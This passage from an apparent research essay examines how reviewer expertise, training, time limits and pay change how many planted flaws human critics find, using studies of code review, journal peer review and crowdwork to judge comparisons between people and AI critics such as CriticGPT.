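After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying where or what kind, and let anyone who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. These 20 people evidently had the knowledge they needed. Several explained that they had been looking for other problems, such as poor programming practice. The warning raised the overall detection rates to 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the unchecked quantity.

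Some of the increase could have come from the second look itself, since nobody got a second look without the warning. But no participant found the ordinary bug on the second look, so more time with the code probably wasn't enough by itself.

The other 60 people missed the flaw both times. Braz and colleagues showed them where it was and asked why they had missed it. For the SQL injection, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, which came up 7 times. For the unchecked quantity, this explanation came up 6 times, while 8 people had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw, which may also reflect a lack of knowledge. Most of the rest said they hadn't been paying enough attention or had concentrated on something else.

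These answers give a rough idea of how much expertise could have helped. If everyone who blamed a lack of knowledge had found the flaw, detection would have risen from 65% to 74% for the SQL injection and from 21% to 30% for the unchecked quantity. Adding the people who mistook one bug for the other would raise the second figure to 42% at most. The gain is therefore about 9 points, or at most 21, which is less than the 26 points that the contractors in the CriticGPT study would have needed.

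Most people said they had missed something because they were inattentive or looking elsewhere, but people aren't always right about why they miss things. Someone who knows that quantities often cause trouble may notice an unchecked one without trying, and a reader without that knowledge may miss it and later think he wasn't concentrating. If so, knowledge matters more than these estimates suggest.

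#### Practice

Braz and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to spot the flaw if they reviewed code more often or actively thought about security when writing code. Years of professional experience did not predict success.

The estimated effects are large. Going up one step on the scale for how often someone reviews code multiplies the odds of finding the flaw by about 2.6. For a developer who would otherwise have an even chance, this means

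2.6 / (1 + 2.6) = 72%

That is a gain of 22 points, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the multiplier from about 1.2 to 5.9. The analysis also included more than 20 characteristics, so at least one was likely to look significant by chance.

The result for thinking about security is more believable because a second experiment found it too. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code with other planted flaws, including the use of MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can break quickly. Participants were more likely to notice the MD5 flaw if they had dealt with security incidents, if looking for flaws was part of their job, or if they thought about security when designing, writing or reviewing code. For another flaw, only thinking about security while writing code made a significant difference.

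In both experiments, people reported their own habits, and those who think about security may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, researchers who want strong human critics would probably do better to ask about people's recent work than about their years of experience.

### Training people to review

Journal reviewers usually know the subject of the papers they review, but few have been taught how to review. If training made them much better at finding errors, a study that used untrained experts would underestimate what people can do.

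Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. They sent the first paper to all the reviewers, then gave one group face-to-face training, another a self-study package, and a third nothing, before sending out the other two papers.

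On the first paper, before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. That is close to the 27% of planted flaws that OpenAI's contractors found in summaries in 2022. The errors and texts were too different for a meaningful comparison, but the 29% figure shows that reviewers for a leading journal can miss most of the major errors in a paper in their own field.

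Training made little difference to how many errors peer reviewers found. In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), an evidence review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The gain of 0.55 errors is about 6 percentage points of recall, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. The figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and Cochrane considers the evidence to be of low certainty. The gain had disappeared six months later, according to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing.

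Short courses may not give people enough practice, but a whole semester of it also had mixed results in *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, a study of university students on an English writing course who were trained to review each other's work. By the end, they were better at spotting surface errors such as faulty grammar and wrongly marked far fewer passages as incorrect, but they were no better at identifying problems with the text as a whole. This kind of training might improve the precision of human critiques more than their recall of serious flaws.

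#### Choosing reviewers by testing them

The *BMJ* reviewers differed from each other much more than the trained reviewers differed from the untrained ones. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors reviewers found in the first paper.

Some of this was luck. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, the number found would still have a standard deviation of

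√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.36

Since the variances of independent effects add up, the reviewers' own differences must account for roughly

√(1.9² − 1.36²) ≈ 1.3 errors

This is about 15 percentage points of recall, more than twice the effect of training. It includes differences in effort as well as ability, because a good reviewer who was busy that week may have found very little.

If these differences were stable and followed a bell curve, the best of ten reviewers would be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. That reviewer would find 4.6 of the nine errors, or 51%, compared with 29% for a typical reviewer. In practice the gain would be smaller, because effort varies from one paper to the next and a single test can't reliably identify the best person. Even so, testing ten qualified people and keeping the best could plausibly raise the human score more than training all ten.

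Researchers who want to know how well experts do could therefore give each candidate a few practice items with known errors, and invite those who do well to review a different set.

### Knowing the project

Someone who has worked on a program for years knows things that no outsider could work out from the changed lines, such as why an odd-looking rule exists or which other parts of the program rely on it. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, research by Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers are more likely to give useful feedback if they have worked with the code before.

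*Human-AI Synergy* reports that developers on 300 open-source projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by human reviewers and 16.6% of those made by AI agents. This 40-point gap is far larger than the 6-point gain from training the *BMJ* reviewers. But it doesn't measure the quality of criticism, so it doesn't show that reviewers who know a project are far better than current agents.

Project knowledge seems to help. Developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, such as a class's new name or a project convention, the highest rate for any type of suggestion. But only about 2,000 of the more than 25,000 human suggestions were of this type, and without them the overall human rate would fall only from 56.5% to about 55%. Developers also adopted 53.7% of the fixes that human reviewers suggested for defects, compared with 16.7% of those from agents.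 If project knowledge explains the gap between humans and agents, it must also have improved people's suggestions about ordinary defects and untidy code, and we can't tell from the study whether it did.

The adoption rate also misses some good criticism. A suggestion counts as adopted only if a later change to the same line brings the code closer to what the reviewer proposed. An agent that correctly points out a bug gets no credit if the developer fixes it differently.

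The researchers looked at 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and another 16.4% were unnecessary. But in 24.0% of cases the developer had applied a different fix, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed the issue, although the researchers could find no matching change. So in about a third of cases the developer seems to have agreed that there was a problem.

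If the same were true of all the unadopted suggestions, the share in which an agent pointed to a problem that the developer accepted would be

16.6% + (83.4% × 0.352) ≈ 46%

This estimate is nearly three times the agents' adoption rate. The human rate would also rise if the researchers counted suggestions the same way, so the estimate doesn't show that agents are as good as people. It is also probably too high, since developers ignored most of the agents' comments, and the ones they answered may have been better than the rest.

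Whether a comment is adopted also depends on who receives it. When people reviewed code written by other people, with no AI agent in the conversation, 47.6% of the conversations led to a related change. When people reviewed code written by AI agents, only 17.5% led directly to one, although about two-thirds of these conversations continued with further replies. Human reviewers are unlikely to become much worse critics when the author is a machine. Of the agents' reviews of human-written code, 24.5% led directly to a change.

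Part of the gap may also come from the authority of human reviewers. To separate authority from quality, researchers could ask maintainers to rate human and AI suggestions with the names removed and say whether each one identified a real problem. They could then have programmers from outside the project review the same changes. The difference between the maintainers' suggestions and the outsiders' would show how much knowing the project helps.

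For now, the 40-point gap is good evidence that developers find human suggestions more usable, but weak evidence about how many flaws a project's own reviewers would find compared with a model or hired contractors.

### Feedback on students' work

Teachers and teaching assistants also criticise work for a living, and researchers have often compared their feedback with a model's. Some studies, however, make no human comparison. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) analysed GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam in Munich. The model had the correct answers, but about 7% of its 2,389 comments still contained an error or something that might confuse a beginner. The researchers decided against a human comparison because students in such a large course would otherwise get no individual feedback.

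Earlier studies comparing models with people reached conflicting results. According to Herklotz and colleagues' summary, Steiss and colleagues found that a model's feedback on students' writing did not outperform human feedback on accuracy, advice for improvement, choice of priorities or tone. Phung and colleagues found that a model's feedback on programming exercises was more correct and more informative than people's. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues describe that work more cautiously, saying that the models approached or surpassed people only under specific conditions.

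Expertise could explain why the model lost to the more expert group and beat the less expert one, but so could the studies' different tasks, models and standards for good feedback. Most of the studies tested models from 2023 or 2024, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do against either group.

The study of nine teaching assistants described earlier is more useful here, because they all worked on the same course and the same researchers scored them. OpenAI's o1 beat their average by 0.6 points out of 10, but the best assistant scored 2.6 points higher than one of the most experienced. Choosing one of those two as the baseline instead of the other would therefore shift the result by about four times o1's lead.

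### How large the effect is

The studies of planted errors allow a rough comparison between different ways of getting better human critics.

| Change | Flaws found before | Flaws found after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training for *BMJ* reviewers | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Supplying the knowledge that developers said they lacked (SQL injection) | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| The same (unchecked quantity) | 21% | 30–42% | 9–21 points |
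| Warning developers about a security flaw (SQL injection) | 65% | 81% | 16 points |
| The same (unchecked quantity) | 21% | 32% | 11 points |
| Taking the best of ten *BMJ* reviewers | 29% | 51% | 22 points |

Only the training and warning rows are measured results. The others are estimates based on people's own explanations or on how much their scores varied, and are probably less reliable.

None of these changes alone would close the 26-point gap between CriticGPT and the contractors on natural bugs, but a combination, such as choosing people by a test and telling them what to look for, could plausibly be enough. The 60-point gap on inserted bugs looks much harder to close. But a model that leads contractors by only 5 or 10 points could easily lose to better-chosen people, so researchers should not describe such a lead as a win over experts.

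The table probably understates how much expertise can matter, because the people in these studies were already qualified, either as medical researchers reviewing medical papers or as people who could read code. Replacing them with more expert people is a smaller step than replacing crowdworkers who have never programmed. Someone who can't read a program will find almost none of its bugs, so for specialised work we learn almost nothing about how a model compares with people who know the subject by comparing it with untrained crowdworkers.

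### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave the same flawed work to a model and to several groups of people with different kinds of expertise. Such an experiment could compare crowdworkers, trained contractors, subject specialists and people who work on the project under review. It would need to use one model and one set of errors, and give every group the same instructions, pay and amount of time.

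Comparing specialists with non-specialists would still mix up subject or project knowledge with general skill, since specialists may also be cleverer or more careful. Researchers could separate the two by giving each person work from both inside and outside their own area. The invented numbers below show how this would work with the maintainers of two software projects.

| | Bugs found in project A | Bugs found in project B |
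|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of A | 60% | 35% |
| Maintainers of B | 40% | 55% |
| Model | 50% | 45% |

The maintainers find an average of 57.5% of the bugs in their own projects and 37.5% in the other team's, so knowing the project raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Differences in team skill or bug difficulty don't affect this comparison, because each team and each project counts equally in both averages. The model finds 47.5% overall, which is more than skilled outsiders find but less than the people who know the code.

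Smaller effects take more reviews to detect. If each review covers one known bug and a typical group finds 30% of the bugs, each group would need about 60 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 26 percentage points, and about 360 for a gain of 10. These numbers hold only if the reviews are independent, so a study in which each person reviews many programs would need more. At 50 minutes per review, as in the CriticGPT study, 360 reviews would take each group 300 hours, which is less than the 469 hours scientists spent rating reviews in the study of *Nature*-family papers.

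## Does more time change the result?

OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes critiquing a short program, and CriticGPT still outperformed them. Another two hours might have helped if they stopped only because they thought they were done, but not if they had already found every bug they were capable of finding.

Studies can report three kinds of time. A time limit is the longest a critic may take. The time used is how long the critic took, which may be much less. Preparation is the time spent before seeing the work, such as the 4 to 16 hours that TasteVal's experts spent reading about their field. "One hour per review" could mean that everyone had to stop after an hour, when some were probably still finding flaws, or that people chose to stop then, in which case a longer limit would change little.

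### Long reviews can miss a lot

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* has unusually good data on how people use their time, because software in the editor logged what the 29 developers did. Without AI help, they took a median of 37 minutes and a mean of 42 to review a program, including about 12 minutes of writing. They found a median of only 50% of the planted problems, yet their median confidence in their reviews was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some may have been short of time, but most of them probably stopped because they were satisfied.

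Developers who started from a correct list of every planted problem had the least left to find, yet their reviews took the longest, at 57 minutes on average. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, but checking someone else's comments plausibly takes a while, so total time is a poor measure of how hard someone searched.

The same doubt applies to the contractors in the CriticGPT study. Their 50 minutes included reading the question, running the code, looking things up and writing the critique. A contractor might spend 40 minutes getting a program to run, then notice one bug and stop.

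### How recall grows with time

A simple model helps to show what a single time limit can hide. Suppose a critic could eventually find a share M of the flaws in a piece of work. In each minute, she has the same small chance of finding any flaw that she is capable of finding and hasn't found yet. After t minutes, her expected recall is

recall(t) = M(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ describes her speed. After τ minutes, she has found 63% of everything she will ever find.

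In an invented example where M is 80% and τ is 60 minutes, a reviewer finds 23% of the flaws in 20 minutes, 45% in 50 minutes and 76% in 180 minutes. Her progress slows because there is less left to find. The last 20 minutes of the three hours add less than 2 percentage points to her recall, compared with 23 for the first 20 minutes.

Suppose a model critic finds 50% of the same flaws. She draws level when 0.8(1 − e^(−t/60)) = 0.5, which gives

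t = 60 × ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 59 minutes

The result can depend on when the researchers stop the human critic. If she needs more than 50 minutes but less than three hours to overtake the model, the model would win in a study with a 50-minute limit and lose in one with a three-hour limit.

However, another critic with the same score after 50 minutes may have nothing more to find.

| Critic | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 180 minutes | Overtakes the model |
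|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (M = 80%, τ = 60 minutes) | 23% | 45% | 76% | After 59 minutes |
| Quick, then stuck (M = 46%, τ = 12 minutes) | 37% | 45% | 46% | Never |
| Finds half the flaws quickly and half slowly | 29% | 46% | 65% | After 63 minutes |

The critic in the last row could also find 80% of the flaws eventually, but τ is 20 minutes for half of those flaws and 180 minutes for the other half. All three critics would have about the same recall in a study that measured it only at 50 minutes.

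The last row is probably the most realistic, because some flaws are harder to find than others. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses a similar pattern in human performance, where people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had been constant over time, they would have succeeded at 25% of three-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Their success rate fell more slowly than that, possibly because the data mixed people of different ability. A mixture of easy and hard flaws has a similar effect on recall, since people find the easy ones first and take longer to find the rest than the first hour would suggest. Researchers therefore can't safely extrapolate from an hour of reviewing to a day.

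Preparation can change the curve itself. If the steady critic reads the manual for an unfamiliar library beforehand and this halves τ to 30 minutes, she finds 65% of the flaws in 50 minutes and overtakes the model after 29 minutes. Reading could also raise M by teaching her to recognise a kind of flaw she would otherwise never notice. Raising M would help the critic who is stuck at 46% much more than extra hours would.

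Researchers can estimate how recall changes with time from a single long session by asking critics to record when they find each flaw. However, people who know they have three hours may begin more slowly than people who have 20 minutes.

### How fast people read code

Software engineers have studied the question by measuring how fast reviewers read code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and reviewing at most 400 lines at once, preferably 200. The blog mikeconley.ca, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average.

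These results don't prove that slowing down helps, because the number of defects may determine how fast a reviewer works. A reviewer who finds ten problems has to stop and describe them, while one reading clean code can move on quickly. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to give people the same code and assign them different amounts of time.

Differences between reviewers could also explain part of the pattern. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes earlier research by Porter and colleagues, who concluded that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and that changing how the team organised its reviews made almost no difference.

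Reading too fast seems unlikely to explain why the contractors lost to CriticGPT. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is perhaps 30 to 50 lines of code. At the recommended limit of 400 lines an hour, reading 40 lines would take six minutes. The contractors had time to do that several times over, even allowing for everything else they had to do. The developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* were closer to the limit. They spent a mean of 42 minutes on programs averaging about 250 lines, or roughly 360 lines an hour, and still missed half of the planted problems.

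Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that even teams that consistently carry out reviews may read faster than the recommended rate. A researcher who gives such reviewers 50 quiet minutes is probably measuring better reviews than they produce in their everyday work.

According to a blog post about the study at mikeconley.ca, reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, and then the rate drops. The blogger doubts that the rate is that steady, since it should depend on the code and the reviewer. But if people do tire after an hour, researchers who want to know what someone can find in three hours should split the time into several sessions.

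### Twenty minutes per question

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recorded accuracy, time and confidence. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

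In the first stage, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. In the second, someone read two of these answers, criticised them and gave a final answer. In the third, someone also read two of the critiques from the second stage, criticised those and gave a final answer. The score was the share of final answers that were correct, so it measures judgement about a question more than the ability to list every flaw.

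| Task | Answer alone | Critique of two answers | Critique of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0%, 16.7 min | 75.0%, 16.0 min | 79.7%, 15.0 min |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7%, 16.3 min | 84.4%, 15.5 min | 85.9%, 12.6 min |

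Average confidence, on a five-point scale, also rose in every task between the first and third stages. It rose most in mathematics, from 3.2 to 4.0, and least in civil-service reasoning, from 3.8 to 4.0. A fourth stage raised accuracy to 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics.

In four of the five tasks, people at the third stage were more accurate than people answering alone and took less time, but they used work that others had already done. In Chinese reading, each final critique took 10 minutes and relied on two answers and two earlier critiques, for a total of about 74 minutes. Five people answering separately would take 89 minutes. Their majority vote was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the final critique, a difference of three questions out of 64. Having people build on each other's work instead of answering separately may matter, but these results are too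 close to show this clearly.

Wen and colleagues also tried harder questions, on which Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, did better than the participants. In mathematics, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time and the model 63.3%. People who had read two of the model's answers were right 68.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.4, compared with 2.2.

People spent an average of 23.2 minutes on each of these mathematics questions alone and 25.4 minutes with the model's answers, both over the supposed limit. This was possible because the researchers set deadlines for whole packages of questions, so people could save time on one question and use it on another. The limit could still have held people back. Wen and colleagues don't report how many people ran short of time, and they didn't test a longer limit. Someone who scored 44% with low confidence might have been unable to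 do the mathematics, or might have needed another half an hour.

The same question applies to the 2024 experiment described earlier, in which critiques of solutions to programming-contest problems didn't significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because they had sampled many solutions to find each one that worked, but sampled only one critique per solution.

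The time limit may have contributed too. Without running the code, a contractor has to check a critic's claim by hand, and a correct claim is little use if time runs out first. More time would make the critiques easier to use, but it would also help people who had no critiques. We can't tell from a single 20-minute limit which effect would be larger, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a critic would help people who have a couple of hours and can run the code.

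### Agents need time too

So far the model critic's recall has been fixed at 50%, but models can also do better with more time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write new tasks of a suitable difficulty for training other models. Raising one agent's limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased its average score from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time helped because the agent had to run another model on a draft to find out how hard it was, and then revise it. More time might help critics in the same way when they can test their suspicions by running a program, which they can't do with an essay.

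By contrast, *Into the Unknown* (2026) found no evidence that longer runs led to better work on open research problems. One DeepSeek model had a median run of 19.5 hours and met 52.6% of one set of marking criteria, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest median, 2.9 hours, and met the largest share. The two studies are compatible because *AutoDataBench* changed the limit for the same agent, whereas *Into the Unknown* compared runs that varied in length. Both agents and people can take longer because they are being thorough or because they are stuck.

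#### Programming contests that last for days

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of people and agents over long periods. It uses contests on the website AtCoder in which people have up to two weeks to write a program that scores as highly as possible on a problem with no known best solution. For one contest, the paper compares current agents with the original contestants at equal elapsed times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off. The people kept improving for days, and the ten best eventually overtook both agents.

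An agent could therefore beat these people in a one-day comparison and lose to them in a longer one, as the model critic does in the invented example. But the human group was made up of the contest's top finishers. Someone who makes a breakthrough on the last day is more likely to finish near the top, so the group's late improvement is probably steeper than that of ten good programmers chosen beforehand. Contestants also got a score whenever they submitted a program, whereas nobody tells a critic how many flaws are left. The result is evidence that people can use long periods well, but not that they would do so when writing critiques.

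The answer may also become outdated quickly. *Infrathon* (2026) tested newer models on making AI software run faster. With the same total computing time, GPT-6 Astra did better with long runs than with short ones on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. Of 150 runs by various models, 90% improved in the second half of their time, though usually only a little.

#### Two critiques instead of one long one

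Extra human time doesn't have to go into one long review. Liu and colleagues use a result about independent attempts that applies to critiques as well. Suppose two equally good contractors each write a critique, and the better one competes against a critique by a third. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the pair wins two-thirds of the time. On the Elo scale, this is a lead of

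400 × log10(2) ≈ 120 points

CriticGPT's lead over a single contractor on natural bugs was 91 points. If Elo ratings predict the outcome correctly, the better of two contractors' critiques would beat CriticGPT's about 54% of the time, for roughly 100 minutes of work instead of 50. In practice the gain would be smaller, because whoever picked the better critique would sometimes disagree with the final judges. But this suggests that CriticGPT's lead on natural bugs was no larger than the effect of doubling the human effort. (On inserted bugs, its lead of about 240 points would take the best of four.)

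### When a time limit belongs in the test

A test meant to help someone choose a reviewer should use the time limit of the job. If raters normally have ten minutes per answer, the test should give them ten minutes, even if they could do much better in an hour. In the invented example, the steady critic finds only 12% of the flaws in ten minutes, so the model leads her by 38 points. Giving her 50 minutes would cut that lead to 5 points and make the model look less useful than it would be in practice.

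A time limit distorts the answer when researchers want to know what flaws people can find. A critic who was still finding flaws when time ran out hasn't shown how many she can find. These researchers should let people continue until they have found nothing new for a while, ideally with a second session on another day. They should also report how many people stopped by choice.

The claim that people can no longer check a model's work may mean that there is too much of it for anyone to spend three hours on each answer. A short time limit is then realistic for most answers, but not for a small sample that a company might check carefully.

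A direct test would be affordable. Researchers could randomly assign contractors to spend 50 minutes or three hours on each review, and ask both groups to keep looking for bugs for the full time. If recall rose from 45% to 76%, as in the example, about 40 reviews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that each review covered one known bug and the reviews were independent. The shorter reviews would take about 33 hours in total, and the longer ones 120.

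## Do pay and incentives change the result?

Pay can affect whether a contractor who has found one bug in a program looks for another, and whether they mention a line that only might be wrong. The same person might therefore write three comments under one contract and ten under another.

A reviewer paid by the hour earns the same whether she writes two comments in that hour or six. A fixed fee per critique rewards finishing quickly. A bonus encourages whatever the researchers count, such as the number of bugs found. Journal reviewers usually work unpaid, so they must have other motives, for example their reputation with the editor.

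Few people who work on software seem to earn more by finding more bugs. Bershadskyy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 of them in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, and half received only a fixed wage. Almost none got a bonus for the quality of their own work, though 12 would have liked one. Nobody had or wanted a penalty for missing bugs. The sample was small and mostly German, but the results suggest that researchers who compare model critiques with those of current reviewers should normally pay the reviewers a flat wage.

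### What critique studies disclose

The two OpenAI studies reveal little about pay. Saunders and colleagues say only that their contractors earned an hourly wage. McAleese and colleagues say that OpenAI paid their contractors to review code, but not how much, on what basis, or whether they received a bonus. The TasteVal researchers report paying their experts $119 an hour.

Quality checks can also act as an incentive. In the CriticGPT study, a more experienced contractor rechecked a random sample of each contractor's ratings of critiques, covering a median of 14% of that person's tasks. McAleese and colleagues don't say whether anyone checked the human-written critiques in the same way, or whether a contractor could lose work because of a bad result.

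### When a doubtful problem is worth reporting

Suppose a critic earns a bonus b for each valid point and loses a penalty c for each false one. If a suspected problem has a probability p of being real, reporting it earns her, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a critic gains $2 for each real flaw she reports and loses $1 for each false one. To maximize her expected pay, she should report any suspected flaw that has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. Without the penalty, she should report every suspicion.

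In an invented example, a program has ten flaws and a reviewer has noticed 20 possible flaws. Three have a 90% chance of being real, three have a 60% chance, four have a 40% chance, and ten have a 10% chance. Her skill and suspicions are the same in every row.

| Bonus and penalty | Points reported | Real flaws named, on average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2, no penalty | 20 | 7.1 | 36% | 71% |
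| $2 and $1 | 10 | 6.1 | 61% | 61% |
| $2 and $2 | 6 | 4.5 | 75% | 45% |
| $2 and $8 | 3 | 2.7 | 90% | 27% |

A model that finds half the flaws would have lower recall than this reviewer under the first two contracts and higher recall under the other two. A study that reported only recall could therefore find either the model or the reviewer better, depending on a penalty that readers might not know about.

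Writing a comment also takes effort. If she values the effort of explaining a problem at k dollars, the threshold rises to (c + k)/(b + c). Even with no penalty for false alarms, a $2 bonus and 50 cents of effort put the threshold at 25%, so she would leave out the ten weakest suspicions.

The formula assumes someone can tell which points are valid. If the researchers pay according to a list of known errors, a critic who finds a real flaw that isn't on the list loses a dollar for it. She then has a reason to report only flaws she expects the researchers to know about already.

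### How long it pays to keep looking

A bonus can also change how long people search. The steady critic in the earlier example could eventually find 80% of the flaws, and her progress slowed with a time constant of 60 minutes. Suppose the work has ten flaws, each worth $20 to her, and she values her time at $60 an hour. She should stop when another minute of searching is expected to earn her less than a dollar. This happens after

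60 × ln((20 × 8)/60) ≈ 59 minutes

By then she has found half of the flaws, the same share as the model in that example. Doubling the bonus keeps her searching for another 42 minutes and raises her recall to 65%. Doubling it again adds another 42 minutes but raises her recall by only 7.5 percentage points. Larger bonuses therefore have diminishing returns even for someone who responds to them perfectly.

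### Paying people to find typos

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, 1,000 crowdworkers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 typos. Workers had to give the line, the misspelled word and the correction, which makes the task a very simple kind of critique.

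Every worker was offered 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get another dollar if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and this group found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers without a bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar regardless of performance also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of 97 cents for those who had to earn it.

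Ho and colleagues suggest that unconditional money improved the work because crowdworkers never regard their pay as fully guaranteed and take more care when more money is at stake. A customer can reject bad work, which costs the worker the fee and lowers their approval rating. A third change to the terms supports this explanation. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

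The gap between the guaranteed fee and the performance bonus was therefore about 2.8 typos out of 20, or 14 percentage points of recall. The bonus alone raised recall by 6.5 points, about as much as training added for the *BMJ* reviewers. The bonus had no penalty for false alarms, and the main result counted only real typos, so some of the gain could have come from people reporting more doubtful cases.

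The details of the bonus mattered too. A five-cent bonus made no clear difference, and neither did a dollar for matching everything the other workers found, perhaps because some people thought this was impossible and gave up. Workers found 1.9 more typos when they had to find 25% of the typos that others found than when they had to find five. The targets were almost the same, since there were 20 typos, but the workers didn't know that. A company that asks reviewers for at least four comments might have the same problem if the reviewers think four is enough.

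### When pay improves quality

Ho and colleagues tried a performance bonus on three other tasks. The bonus helped only on the tasks where people who spent longer also did better.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
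| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No clear link | No significant effect |

People copying handwriting were already 95.2% accurate, so they had little room to improve. The transcribers, at 75.4%, had much more room, but they may have been unable to make out the words. A contractor who doesn't know a Python library has a similar problem at first, but she can look it up, and a bonus might persuade her to.

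Similarly, Ho and colleagues report that a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 papers on laboratory experiments found that performance pay improved average results where effort helps, as in memory tasks, clerical work and problem-solving.

In 2009, by contrast, Mason and Watts found in two experiments on Mechanical Turk that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who earned less. Paying by quota, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece.

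The two results may be compatible. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used easy tasks or gave workers extra instructions. Workers who already know what counts as good enough have little reason to do better work for more money, but they can earn more by doing more tasks. Critique seems closer to proofreading, because reviewers rarely know how many flaws there are or how many their employer expects them to find.

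Another way to reward accuracy is to compare people's answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Horton, Chen and Shaw tested social and financial incentives on crowdworkers. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes their finding that the two best schemes added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. One of them cut people's pay when they disagreed with others. This would be a poor way to pay critics, because human reviewers of the same *Nature*-family paper rarely make the same criticism. A penalty for disagreement would apply to most of their points, including valid ones that only one person noticed.

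### Paying people to find bugs

Bershadskyy and colleagues also ran an experiment on code review itself. They gave 67 participants, recruited mainly from a German computer science faculty, a Java program of about 40 lines with three planted bugs. The participants marked the lines they thought were wrong and could stop whenever they liked. They worked under one of three contracts, which the researchers designed to pay about €30 on average:

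- a fixed payment;
- €25 plus about €2.50 for each bug that the other people in the session found on average;
- a fixed payment plus a large bonus for finding all three bugs, minus a charge for each minute and each marked line.

The last contract was meant to imitate unpaid open-source work, where finishing a project is its own reward but takes time that people could spend on something else. The charge for marking lines was there partly because a participant could otherwise have marked every line and collected the bonus. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2022) give its formula in their published plan for the experiment, which has the same title:

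pay = fixed payment + completion bonus − (time × time penalty) − (marks × mark penalty)

The researchers scored people with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect review.

| Contract | Average F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Bonus for the group's results | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |
| Bonus for finding everything, with charges | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |

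People on a fixed payment did best, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but none of the differences in F1 was statistically significant. The experiment was so small that it could reliably detect only very large effects. The difference in time between the two bonus contracts was significant.

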